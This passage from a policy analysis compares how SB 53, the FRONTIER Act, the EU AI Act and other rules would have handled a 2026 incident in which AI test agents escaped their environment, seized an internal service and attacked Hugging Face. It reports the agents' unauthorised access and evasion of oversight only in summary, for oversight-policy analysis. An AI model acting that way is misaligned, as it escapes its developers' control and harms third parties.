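The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because without it every successful red-team test could lead to a report to the government. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such definition. The bill is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack, when the public did not yet know about the attack. It reflects an assumption, which developers shared, that the effects of a test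 would stay inside the test environment.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October lists agents that escape from secure testing environments among the dangers that federal standards should cover, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. That is an improvement, but she included this danger because it had already taken people by surprise in the summer. The companies put unintended access into their September accord for the same reason.

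A rule's definitions can also be out of date by the time it is proposed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the capacity to access secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had already done that before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September.

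### One breach under different rules

Some rules, such as a ban on a named use or a review for certain kinds of weapon, work only if the people who wrote them predicted the harm. Other rules depend much less on prediction, because a company can report that something has gone wrong, or pay for the damage, even if nobody foresaw it. The Hugging Face breach is a useful case for comparing the two kinds, because its timeline is public and apparently nobody had pictured hundreds of agents organising an attack.

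A list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, would not have helped, because OpenAI was testing its agents. The EU's act also exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and one of the two models was still unreleased.

A compulsory review would have missed it too. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before release. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Like the voluntary review under Trump's June order, this one would happen only if a release was planned, and it would cover the model, not the test environment.

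Reporting rules look more promising. On 4 July 2026, a week before the attack, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The table shows when each rule would have required a report if it had been in force and its reporting period had started with that discovery.

| Rule | Report due | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | 7 July | Probably, as a loss of control |
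| AI Incident Reporting Act (7 days) | 11 July | Probably, if the government had designated the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act (15 days) | 19 July | Doubtful, because it happened in a test |
| California's SB 53 (15 days) | 19 July | Doubtful, because nobody was hurt |

The differences come from the definitions. SB 53, the only one of the four that was in force, counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if they show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act counts any "loss of control", in or out of a test, but doesn't define the phrase. Houchin supported that bill partly because of the breach, saying that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of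 Advanced AI*, 2026).

The seven-day rule comes from another of Moran's bills. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts to evade human oversight among the incidents developers would have to report. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, the day the seven-day report would have been due.

A report on 7 July would have reached the Commerce Department on the day OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, four days before the attack. The department would have had to review it and could have ordered an outside assessment, but probably not in time. An earlier report would have been much more useful. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw some of what the agents were doing, and a report within 72 hours would have arrived six weeks before the attack.

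Under the FRONTIER Act, the time limit starts when the developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A court might well treat that team's knowledge as the company's, which would give OpenAI a strong reason to make sure such news reached the managers responsible for incidents.

If a broad rule makes developers report every time an agent tries something forbidden, officials could receive thousands of reports and overlook the important one. INPO's reports were useful to other nuclear plants because those plants were warned, but the FRONTIER Act would not require anyone to warn other developers. From 2028, the official would send Congress a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

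### Audits, whistleblowers and lawsuits

An auditor can find an unforeseen problem only if the scope of the audit allows it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. That framework may leave out the danger that matters, which is also a weakness of the audits in the White House accord.

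The bill goes further for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the framework and the monitoring were adequate, including for models that only their own staff use. The organisation would report at least every six months. Such an assessor could have asked OpenAI why it was not using its product monitoring in its hacking tests, even if no law mentioned those tests.

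The assessor would also have something at stake. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to meet the bill's safety standard, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. But hardly anyone could sue it, because the bill gives licensed assessors immunity from claims over catastrophic risks except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The standard is also rather generous to developers. A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an assessor who expected enormous benefits could approve a very dangerous model.

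Whistleblower protection needs even less foresight from lawmakers, because an employee only has to notice that something is wrong. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents, but an engineer on another team who came across the agents' notes might not qualify. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. Obernolte's separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, but the committee had not taken it up for amendment by late November 2026.

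Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts usually ask whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not anyone could have foreseen the harm. Suppose a developer faces a 10 per cent chance of causing £50 million of damage in a way nobody has yet imagined, and general monitoring that costs £1 million would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the monitoring is worth buying because it saves the developer £2.5 million in damages on average. Under negligence, the developer may expect to pay no damages for such harm, and so choose not to spend the £1 million.

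Two bills would let people sue over hacking by AI agents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Lawsuits are a poor remedy for a disaster that costs more than the responsible company owns. Victims also have to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI worked it out.

Lawmakers who create a power to halt a model must still define what triggers it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, including one in internal use, if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act on a preliminary view, and that first order would lapse after at most 45 days. Anyone who defied it could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and prison if they did so wilfully. A short order based on a preliminary view suits a danger that nobody yet understands.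 But the Hugging Face breach came nowhere near the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary could have intervened only by concluding that the next breach might reach them.

### Turning a promise into a duty

California's SB 53 turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The company still chooses most of the framework's content, but the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking a promise it has published.

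New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group of state laws. The EU's act covers more models because its computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and it allows much larger fines.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
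|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
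| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Under Article 101 of the EU's act, the maximum fine for a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, about ten minutes of revenue for a company of that size. Repeated violations would add up, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but a fine that small will not deter a company from breaking the law to avoid a six-week delay.

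The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, falls between a voluntary commitment and a binding rule. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they must obey the AI Act either way, and signing is one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

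The code requires signatories to assess four named risks (biological and similar weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation) and to search for others. The second requirement is especially useful for unforeseen harms. Stelling and colleagues found that few companies' own frameworks promise such a search.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on some promises that no AI law mentions, because federal law forbids companies from deceiving consumers. This power is strong but slow, as Facebook's case shows. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. A settlement became a binding order in 2012. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

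The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, which is why the fine came eight years after the accusation. It also has to show that a claim was likely to affect consumers' choices, which is easier for a claim about a privacy setting than for a paragraph about biological weapons in a long policy document. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did in February 2026, has probably not deceived anyone.

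These powers are too new to have much of a record. New York cannot penalise anyone until 2027, and the European Commission gained its power to fine model developers only in August 2026. An early dispute in California concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High risk for hacking. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by leaving out safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous. The two disagreed over whether the safeguards applied to any model with High hacking ability or only to those that could also work alone for long periods.

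### Do companies promise less when a promise binds them?

A company that can be sued over its own document has a reason to promise less in it. If OpenAI had never promised those safeguards, The Midas Project could not have accused it of breaking that promise.

Anthropic dealt with this by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law in December 2025 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Competition explains this change at least as well as the possibility that the new law made Anthropic more cautious about what it promised, which was not among the reasons Anthropic gave. OpenAI had added its clause about competitors in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53.

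Promising less isn't always worse for the public. Suppose a company voluntarily promises ten safety tests and runs seven. If it promises only six because the promise is legally binding, and runs all six, the public gets one fewer test but knows which tests it can count on. If the law also requires at least eight, the public gets more tests and can rely on them. SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain topics but lets the company decide how demanding the framework is. The minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act could keep companies from choosing weak standards, depending on what the Commerce official writes.

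Even under the bill, companies could weaken any commitment above the legal minimum. A developer that made a major change to its framework would have 30 days afterwards to publish a justification. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, it explained the change on the same day, so the removal would have been lawful.

### The federal bills of late 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had several proposals and had passed none of them.

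| Proposal | Main idea | Position |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, audits, 72-hour incident reports, emergency orders | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down; government orders after an incident | In committee; Lieu wants a vote before January |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release | In committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Government-led process to test and verify models | Part of a framework that Senator Mark Warner released in July |
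| Anthropic's draft | Testing, outside evaluators, court-ordered halts | Private draft, shared with lawmakers |
| Senate "duty of care" | Proof of reasonable precautions against harm | Under negotiation in September |

The Senate proposal would need the least foresight. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which reposts a Reuters report, says the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Government auditors could also test the products. Such a duty can cover a danger nobody has listed, because it depends on how careful the company was. But Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", and until regulators or courts decide, a developer can't be sure what it has to do.

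Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to listing the harms it covers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the government could halt a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to order the halt. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents had caused harm on that scale.

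Both texts would also restrain the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft has a similar clause, which the company had its own reasons to want after losing the use of its best models for nearly three weeks that summer. But a public order with written reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal would be better for everyone than a private request that no developer dares to refuse.

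The hardest argument in Congress is over how much states may regulate AI developers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. These are largely the rules that need the least foresight. If Congress defined an incident badly, as the Kill Switch Act may do, no state could try a better definition. Some people want companies to experiment with safeguards because nobody yet knows what works. The same reasoning supports letting states experiment with laws.

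The Trump administration has opposed such experiments even in a Republican state. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent, but in February the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill did not pass.

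Trahan now wants federal law to override only weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand, according to a summary she released on 19 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that she would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

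In November the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he would veto new rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January.
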